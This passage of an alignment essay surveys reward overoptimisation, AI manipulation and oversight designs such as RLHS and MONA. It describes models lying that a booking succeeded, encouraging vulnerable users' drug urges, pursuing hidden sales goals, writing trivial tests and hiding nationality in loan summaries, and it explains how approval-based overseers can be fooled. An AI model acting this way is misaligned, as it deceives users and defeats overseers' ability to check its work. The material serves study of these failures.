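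The estimate assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals, at most, the values of similar outcomes. People's wants have much more structure than that, as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion example shows. The true requirement is therefore probably much smaller, but nobody has calculated it.

### Experiments with reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training other reward models on its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers against those reward models, either by training the language model further or by generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-n). As they optimised harder, the scores from those reward models kept rising, but the scores from the gold model rose and then fell.

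Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that training a reward model on more comparisons raises the highest gold score it can reach, but very slowly. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and best-of-n chose from up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula, achieving the same improvement again after going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would require increasing the total to about 1.2 billion. For the smallest model, a formula without the square root fits almost as well, and it gives a total of 150 million.

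Both experiments treat the gold model's output as the truth, so they measure only a system's errors in predicting its judge, not the judge's own errors.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided this limitation by using problems with known answers. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each school maths problem, and a reward model picked one. As the number of answers grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, methodical solution to a laundry problem, but it halved the wrong person's load.

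### Better models, less search and more caution

Larger models and fresh human feedback both reduce the damage. SimBench found that larger models predict group judgements better, and in the 2022 study larger reward models also reached higher gold scores. Developers can also retrain a reward model on fresh human feedback as the AI's behaviour changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

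Limiting the search helps most against rare, large errors. In the example where one plan is overrated by 10, suppose the system picks at random from its ten highest-rated plans. It chooses the overrated one only a tenth of the time, and the average true value rises from 0 to about 2.4. When the errors follow a bell curve with s = 1, the same rule lowers the average from 2.3 to 1.9. Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, known as quantilisers. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, pursuing a goal that contains only a little information about human values can still improve on the starting point if the designers limit the agent's capabilities by the right amount.

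The difficulty is knowing how much to optimise. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality keeps improving, keeps declining, or reverses direction once as the search grows. Developers can therefore find the best stopping point easily if they can measure true quality on a sample. They can do that for maths problems, but not when quality depends on the judgements of people who will live beside a dam in eighty years.

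A system can also lower the scores of unfamiliar options. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. When the second network reproduced them badly, they treated the answer as unusual and lowered its score. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy on the school problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the harder reasoning tasks it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer scored 22.1%.

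This kind of caution can rule out good plans because they are unfamiliar. A system that avoided everything unlike past projects would rarely build a terrible dam, but it would also miss many of the improvements people hope to get from a superintelligence.

### What accuracy would have to mean

A low average error is the wrong standard for a system that searches this hard. Suppose it never overestimates any plan by more than a, and underestimates the best plan by at most b. Then

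value of chosen plan ≥ its prediction − a ≥ prediction for best plan − a ≥ value of best plan − b − a

so the system loses at most a + b by trusting its predictions. It can badly underrate thousands of other plans without increasing this loss. But the limit on overestimates has to hold for every plan the search can reach, including plans unlike anything in the system's data. It also has to be a limit on how far the prediction exceeds the plan's real worth, since a perfect forecast of mistaken approval could still be a huge overestimate.

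Testing typical plans can't establish such a limit, because overestimates are concentrated among the plans the system ranks highest. It is better to let the system search as hard as it will in use and then check those plans. People could do this for decisions they can reverse within a few months. The check would come too late for the valley, so the system should build the dam only if the dam's predicted score exceeds the score for leaving the valley alone by more than the largest possible overestimate.

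## Why is an accurate model of human minds dangerous?

A planner that can't find a dam the townspeople would approve of can instead raise its score by changing what they approve of. The model that predicts their verdict on a plan can also predict how they will respond to a letter, a rumour or a power cut, so the planner can search through letters and rumours just as it searches through plans.

### Searching for the right message

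Suppose a model gives the probability that Fred will vote for the dam after reading any message m. The system drafts many messages, runs each one through the model, and sends

m* = the message with the highest P(Fred votes yes | m)

In an example with invented numbers, the system predicts a 40% chance that Fred votes for the dam if he gets a plain leaflet about flood control, 55% if he gets a letter from his old teacher, and 70% if he gets a false story that the local factory will close without the dam. The system sends the false story because it has the highest predicted chance of success. The formula doesn't distinguish between informing Fred and deceiving him. The system can also search for events that would change his vote, such as a power cut the night before.

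A poor model of human minds gives Fred some protection, because the message with the highest predicted effect usually turns out less persuasive than predicted (the winner's curse). Better models weaken this protection, and GPT-4 already predicted the results of survey experiments well enough to help choose messages.

### Changing the judge

Suppose the dam is finished and the reservoir smells in summer. Each year a system earns a score equal to the townspeople's average approval, out of 10. It can do nothing, clean the water, or run a yearly campaign to convince people that the smell is a sign of a healthy lake, which is false. The campaign irritates people in the first year, but from the second year they believe it and like the reservoir much more. The invented totals are:

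| | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years | 10 years, by the original standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Clean the water | 7 | 14 | 21 | 70 | 70 |
| Run the campaign | 4 | 13 | 22 | 85 | 40 |

A system that looks one or two years ahead cleans the water, but one that looks three or more years ahead runs the campaign, which is the worst choice by people's original standards. The system only adds up predicted approval, so it can choose the campaign without any hostility towards the town.

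Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why a longer horizon can favour influence. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system that looks fewer steps ahead can't discover them in training. Influence also tends to lower a system's reward at first, and a longer horizon leaves more time to make up the loss. But a longer horizon can also reduce influence, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid misleading headlines.

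A system may also gain by making people easier to predict. Suppose Fred is equally likely to want a comedy or a thriller on any evening, and the system can't tell which. He rates the right film 10 and the wrong one 0, so the system's choices average 5. If a year of narrow recommendations leaves him wanting only thrillers, and rating them 7, the average rises to 7. But Fred is worse off than if he had kept his old tastes and chosen for himself, which would have averaged 10.

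This second incentive comes from uncertainty, so better prediction reduces it. A perfect predictor would know Fred's mood each evening and score 10 without changing him. But the incentive to run the reservoir campaign would remain. A rule that let a system act only where people's wants are predictable could also encourage the system to simplify those wants, if the rule measured predictability after the system had influenced people.

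### Steering the answers

A system that learns its values from people can influence what they teach it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an example called "Cake or Death". An agent thinks its correct values are equally likely to favour baking cakes or killing people. It can bake one cake, which is worth 1 if cake is the correct value, or cause three deaths, which are worth 3 if death is. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which value is right.

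If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is only 0.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the answer favours. It should judge each result by the values it will then know to be correct:

value of asking = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

So the agent asks. But a designer can easily write a formula that judges those results by the agent's present, undecided values. Each cake and each death then counts for half, so asking is worth only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and the agent prefers not to ask.

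Correcting the formula doesn't help if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts that the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5 by its undecided values. So the agent doesn't ask, although it would have if it had no idea what they would say. In this case, a better model of people makes the agent worse at learning from them. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up part of its score to ask and get the answer "cake".

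Armstrong lists subtler ways for a capable agent to get the answers it prefers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word the question ambiguously. An agent that generalises from examples could also pick the example that leads to the conclusion it wants. For instance, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of the train. In extreme cases, the agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel it receives answers through and send itself the answers.

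Armstrong's solution for idealised agents is that no action may change, on average, what the agent expects its values to be. An agent that knows the programmers will say "cake" must already value cake. It can still learn from an answer it can't foresee, because the possible changes balance out. The condition must also hold given any further fact. Otherwise, an agent that doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce would avoid hearing that the harder one is right. On average, this news wouldn't shift its values towards cake or death, but it would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1. He also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values because it gains nothing by preventing or encouraging them. In 2015, nobody knew how to build general agents that met his condition.

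### Training on users' approval

Some of these incentives have already affected language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

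In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them to act on their urges, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having a second model remove bad conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. Their work therefore supports the argument about approval but leaves the argument about longer horizons untested,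 and it involved no real people.

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, along with other changes that OpenAI thinks also contributed. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward slower kinds of influence.

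In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, values or actions received more approval than average.

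The ratings differed according to whether users noticed the harm. Users rated conversations below average when they had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, but above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Training on such ratings would encourage the harm that users missed, while discouraging the harm they noticed. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may be unusual.

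A company can also give a model a goal that users never see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants with scripted customers. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies, so models don't have to behave this way.

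Real people can be vulnerable to such advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and what people then believe and do, in decisions about public policy, money and health in the United States, Britain and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict their effect on people, so counting those tactics may not show how dangerous a model is.

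### Debaters, canvassers and a secret instruction

AI is also better than expert humans at changing minds in a written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The humans competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The table gives the change in agreement, in percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

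| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage probably came from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing false claims.

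In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence. Professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, although their firm had spent years raising money for that charity. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

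All these participants had agreed to a long conversation about a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could influence people during more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

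The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect on the vote could be zero.

The effect was small partly because 40% of the covert group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument weren't persuaded more. The arguments were also brief, typically 54 words in a covert conversation compared with 212 in the open one. The covert group still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

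Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained. It followed one fixed instruction and could not learn over the eight weeks which arguments worked on which users. A system rewarded for changing minds could learn this, and could also learn to steer conversations towards its subject. So the result is reassuring about a company that quietly edits a chatbot's instructions, but much less so about a system that searches an accurate model of each user for arguments that would work.

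### Do unpredictable brains protect people?

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argues that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate than many accounts of superintelligence assume. In one account, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with everyone dead. No intelligence could plan that chain, because some of the events would be unpredictable. A system also couldn't reliably choose a message by testing it on an exact simulation of a person's brain, because the person might react differently from the simulation.

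Heninger suspects that the best possible models of people are rules of thumb, and that the limit on how far people can be persuaded may be fairly low. He suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, but AI Impacts had not yet done so.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues counter part of this argument, because the AI changed opinions without simulating anyone's brain. A system that needs 51% of the town's votes can rely on average responses, which are often predictable when individual ones aren't. In a conversation, it can also adjust after each reply, so it doesn't have to predict the whole exchange. Chaos therefore gives a population little protection against ordinary persuasion.

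The experiments don't settle whether the ceiling is low. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than coached debaters, which fits Heninger's guess. But it was following one standard strategy in short conversations with strangers. The covert experiment is weak evidence about chaos, because rare openings and short messages could explain its small effect. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing, which is where unpredictability should matter most.

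### Could the model itself be a person?

To find the message that works best on Fred, a system might run a detailed simulation of him through a thousand conversations, some of them frightening or humiliating. If the simulation can have experiences, the search harms someone even if the real Fred never receives a message.

Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, studies how they react to different conditions, and destroys them when no longer useful. This would happen inside the computer, so people who watched only the AI's effects on the outside world could miss it.

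In a 2008 essay, *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. An AI trying to predict people looks for the models that fit them best, and a sufficiently good model of a person might be a person. The AI could create and delete many such models while comparing hypotheses. He proposes a test that clears a program only if it is definitely not a person, even if the test then fails to clear some simple programs that aren't people. This wouldn't require a complete theory of what makes something a person, only enough understanding to recognise some programs that aren't. The AI would have to do without any model that the test can't clear, including some accurate and harmless ones.

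Hibbard's design shows how large the problem could become. His modelled citizens take interactive tours of possible futures, and a planner has to consider bad futures as well as good ones. If eight billion modelled citizens each toured a thousand futures, there would be eight trillion tours, some of them through wars and famines. Christiano's 2012 definition doesn't require anyone to run the emulated person it describes, but an AI trying to estimate that person's conclusions might run something similar.

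This danger remains even if chaos makes the predictions inaccurate, because a copy of Fred that soon stops behaving like him could still be someone who suffers.

Coarser models would probably avoid the problem for many predictions. A system can forecast the vote on the dam from people's ages, addresses and past opinions, and hardly anyone thinks such a simple statistical model can suffer. Leaving out fine detail may even improve the forecast, as with AI weather models.

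But a model can leave out physical detail and keep a great deal of psychological detail. Such a model could be conscious if consciousness depends on how thoughts and feelings affect each other, though no simulation could be if consciousness depends on living tissue. Predicting how Fred would revise his deepest values after years of argument might require a model that reproduces much of how his thoughts and feelings interact. Coarse models are therefore easier to trust for predicting votes and averages than for predicting the long reflection at the centre of CEV. When Fred is alive and the decision can wait, a system could ask him instead of simulating him.

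## Can a design use these predictions safely, or manage with fewer?

A system that asks the townspeople for their judgement instead of simulating them still has to choose when to ask. People give foresight approval when they judge an action before knowing its results, and hindsight approval when they judge it after seeing the results.

If the system asks the townspeople in advance whether it should convince everyone that the reservoir's summer smell is healthy, they will say no. If it asks after years of the campaign, they will believe the story and approve. With foresight approval, the system gains nothing by changing people's minds later, because they have already judged the plan. But the townspeople would also have approved the reservoir without knowing about the mercury in the fish. Only hindsight approval can use what they learn once some of them fall ill.

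A system can partly combine the two. It can learn from past actions what tends to follow from them, show today's people the predicted results of a new action, and let them decide before anything happens. Hibbard's tours of the future work this way. This depends on people understanding what they see. If the forecast shows a town with unfamiliar machines, customs and beliefs, today's townspeople may give up on judging it and just check whether its inhabitants look happy. The inhabitants' opinion then decides, as it does with hindsight approval. The same happens if the forecast consists mainly of the inhabitants' written reports about their own lives.

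### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that these people often judge an answer by predicting its results. Someone who has just received advice about televisions doesn't yet know how well the purchase will turn out, so they rate the advice on their expectations. A chatbot can raise those expectations by giving better advice or by exaggerating.

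Their alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which works in five steps:

1. The chatbot answers a customer's questions about three products.
2. The customer, played by a language model, buys one of them or nothing.
3. A "world model", also a language model, simulates what happens next. For example, the customer finds out whether the television has the 8K resolution they needed.
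4. A simulated judge compares two such episodes, with the outcomes in view, and picks the better service.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred episode.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on judgements made straight after the conversation. One of these told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when neither did. The chatbot trained with RLHS said that none of the three had it.

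They then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 real people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. "Real benefit" in the table is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

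| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a company that collected only the earlier ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

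Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to discourage lying. The world model can work without reading the conversation, so a false claim about a television doesn't improve the simulated television. If the world model makes mistakes, the chatbot can't produce more of them by misleading the customer. To test this, they had a small chatbot, Llama 2 7B, use its own underlying model as the world model. The ratings here come from simulated customers, on a scale from −1 to 1:

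| Training | Rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| RLHS, outcomes from a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| RLHS, outcomes from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Using the weaker simulator reduced the benefit only slightly. So separating the outcome from the chatbot's answer seems to remove most of the incentive to lie about facts that the simulation later reveals.

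RLHS doesn't remove the incentive to change what the customer wants. Its mathematics treats the customer's preferences as fixed, and the experiments fixed them by assigning a requirement. If a chatbot talked people out of caring about resolution, they could be happy with the wrong television in every simulation. The simulated customer also has to react to what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can still influence the result through the customer.

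The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the value left out by stopping after N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is how much each step counts compared with the one before. For a television, a few steps are enough. For the dam, suppose each year counts 99% as much as the year before and the best and worst years differ by 1. The whole future is then worth up to 100, and a simulation that covers all eighty years of the dam's life still leaves out up to 44. A simulation that long would also run into the limits that chaos and changing wants put on any forecast.

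### Approving one step at a time

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", relies on foresight approval instead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to stop AI systems from learning multi-step tricks, even ones that nobody notices.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. If blocking a camera now lets an agent cheat later, the reward for cheating also strengthens the habit of blocking the camera. At each step, the ordinary agent learns to maximise

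reward now + expected later rewards

while a MONA agent learns to maximise

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The AI is therefore rewarded for blocking the camera only if doing so looks like a good idea to the overseer at the time. In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare people's understanding to a spotlight at night. Other methods try to widen the spotlight so that people can judge more of what an AI does, while MONA tries to give the AI no reason to act outside it.

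Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks. Both agents received the same feedback at every step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a program that counts the items in a list, for example, it might test only the empty list and then write a program that always returns zero. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.

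In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but for an English teacher with identical finances it warned that little money was left over. The MONA agent scored about 70%, the best possible score without using nationality.

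The third task was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the published results for neural networks, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

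MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. A chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long programs.

### What MONA costs

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025. They proposed it for much more capable systems whose mistakes people can't detect.

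The loss may be smaller than the example suggests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's designers, Filan recalls that Lee and the commentators took Move 37 seriously once they saw it. Many other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people after they look about ten moves ahead. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's estimates and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner likes the idea and expects the program to do well, because people can recognise good ideas they couldn't have had themselves. For instance, Lindner often finds a student's research proposal excellent despite not being able to come up with it.

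A theorem supports this up to a point. If the overseer approves each action according to how well an expert would do after it, and training works perfectly, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it always picks the action after which the expert would do best, and the expert may not. But the theorem assumes that the overseer knows accurately how well the expert would do after each action.

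Heath tested a less perfect overseer in the camera task. The original experiment calculated approval from a known good strategy, while Heath used simple statistical models that had learned from examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. This doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at everything has little chance to cheat. Heath also ran most versions only once, and the best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Longer training could make the agent competent, or it could bring the cheating back.

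### How foresight turns into hindsight

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides | The drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally after this action | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Judges whether the action looks useful if the AI carries on | Misses good plans the overseer can't follow |
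| Asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | They may foresee a high score without mentioning the trick behind it |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and looks at the score | The AI can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the AI finish the task in a simulation | The AI gains from any trick that works in the simulation |
| Waits for the real outcome | The same as ordinary training |

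The main experiments used the second method. Another experiment was close to the fourth method. A frozen copy of the model read each loan summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

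This result matters for RLHS, whose judge also looks at a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for flattery, which is a one-step trick, but warn that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step tricks. For future superhuman systems, they would rather use foresight approval and deal with one-step tricks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

The two sets of experiments are consistent. RLHS prevents the chatbot from changing the simulated facts, which was enough when the chatbot could cheat only by lying about a television. In the loan task, the facts were never in doubt, and the agent cheated by influencing whoever made the decision. A system advising the town about the dam could both lie about the facts and influence the people deciding.

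### Arguments against short-sighted training

MONA requires the overseer to do much of the predicting. A developer who uses ordinary training to teach an AI to write emails can wait for the reply and reward the email accordingly, but MONA's overseer has to judge the email before it is sent. This is a much weaker objection to MONA when plans are very long, because nobody can wait eighty years to reward a decision about a dam. Someone has to predict the consequences, and MONA's supporters would rather people did it than an AI whose goals they can't check.

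Critics also argue that approval and reward can come to the same thing. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. A developer can turn this into an ordinary reward:

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in s′)

The subtracted term cancels the advantage of moving into a situation where approval is easy to earn. An agent that plans far ahead to maximise R therefore does best by taking the most approved action at every step, as a short-sighted agent would. So short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking, and an AI that has to guess which actions a far-sighted overseer will like may get good at planning far ahead.

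The reply is that the two methods have the same ideal result but fail in different ways. In one experiment, an AI learned to drive a racing boat in circles because it earned more points by hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race. The designers hadn't foreseen this when they chose the points. A person asked to approve each action would soon have objected. This is a reasonable argument for approval when the overseer understands the task, but a weaker one when the AI understands it much better.

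The overseer can also reintroduce manipulation by imagining what the AI will do next. Filan describes an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue, including some propaganda in favour of AI. The imagined propaganda may persuade the overseer, or the overseer may expect the book to sell well. Either way, the overseer approves the first paragraph partly because of the manipulation that will follow.

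Lindner accepted that a manipulative strategy like this could earn the highest approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training improves an agent through many small changes, and each early step of the plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as honest work. Filan answered with a story in which small changes are enough. An AI that designs chemicals happens to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and contented. The overseer imagines liking it later and approves it now, so the AI learns to make the next one a little stronger. Lindner didn't rule this out, but said that in such cases the future reward has leaked into the approval.

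Filan concluded that the danger lies with overseers who have a medium amount of foresight, enough to see that an action will lead to a high score but not that it gets there dishonestly. Overseers who don't foresee the high score have no special reason to approve the action, and those who also foresee the dishonesty will refuse. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to foresee the score but not the dishonesty, but agreed that a prediction market could produce this combination.

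Suppose a superintelligent forecaster tells townspeople, correctly, that 85% of them will be happy with a reservoir in ten years, but doesn't mention that a campaign of lies will make them happy. This accurate forecast makes their approval of the reservoir less trustworthy than it would have been without a forecast. To be safe, the forecaster has to explain how the result comes about in terms they can follow.

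Even perfect approval from the overseer doesn't guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues note that an AI may have picked up goals of its own in training, and could use a single step to commit its later selves to them. Lindner advises choosing the largest step in which the AI can't do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For instance, an overseer might check a day-long research project after the first hour. Much of the work on a dam, such as surveys, roads and foundations, can be divided into steps that meet this limit, but closing the gates to flood the valley can't.

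### The harm that builds up slowly

Short horizons can also do damage. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean judging AI systems by whether users like the answer they have just received. The paper collects research on the effects of using such systems for months or years. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, AI made the doctors more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Other studies link flattering chatbots to less willingness to repair quarrels with other people, and to a feeling that human company takes too much effort.

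This is a survey of other people's research, and Denton and colleagues don't claim that training methods alone cause these harms. Some effects are beneficial. For example, AI companions can reduce loneliness, especially for people who already have some friends.

MONA is short-sighted in a different sense, because its overseer is supposed to look far ahead. But approving one step at a time makes gradual harm hard to see. A doctor's AI assistant might give a thousand useful answers that a sensible overseer would approve one by one, and still leave the doctor less able to work without it. To notice this, the overseer would have to judge the pattern of answers as well as each answer.

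Denton and colleagues want developers to train on evidence about people's long-term well-being. Companies that recommend videos and posts tried something similar when they moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users came back over the following months, but people also come back to things they are addicted to. Better measures are slow and expensive, and the results usually arrive after the company has finished the model. It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed to a change in someone's life.

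Long-term signals also bring back the problem with hindsight approval. Denton and colleagues recognise a related danger of paternalism. They want developers to say whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values, and they don't want a single fixed idea of the good life to replace what people ask for. They leave open how to balance long-term welfare against those requests.

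### Agents that do what their overseer would approve

Some designs are meant to need fewer predictions. MONA grew out of one of them, Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, rather than working out which action would best serve a goal of its own. If the overseer wouldn't want it to gather power or resist being switched off, the agent has no reason to.

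The agent still has to predict the overseer's rating, including for actions the overseer has never considered. Forecasts about floods and electricity are also still needed, as they are with Christiano's formula for judging actions, but here the overseer makes them. An agent that searches through millions of actions can also overoptimise the predicted rating.

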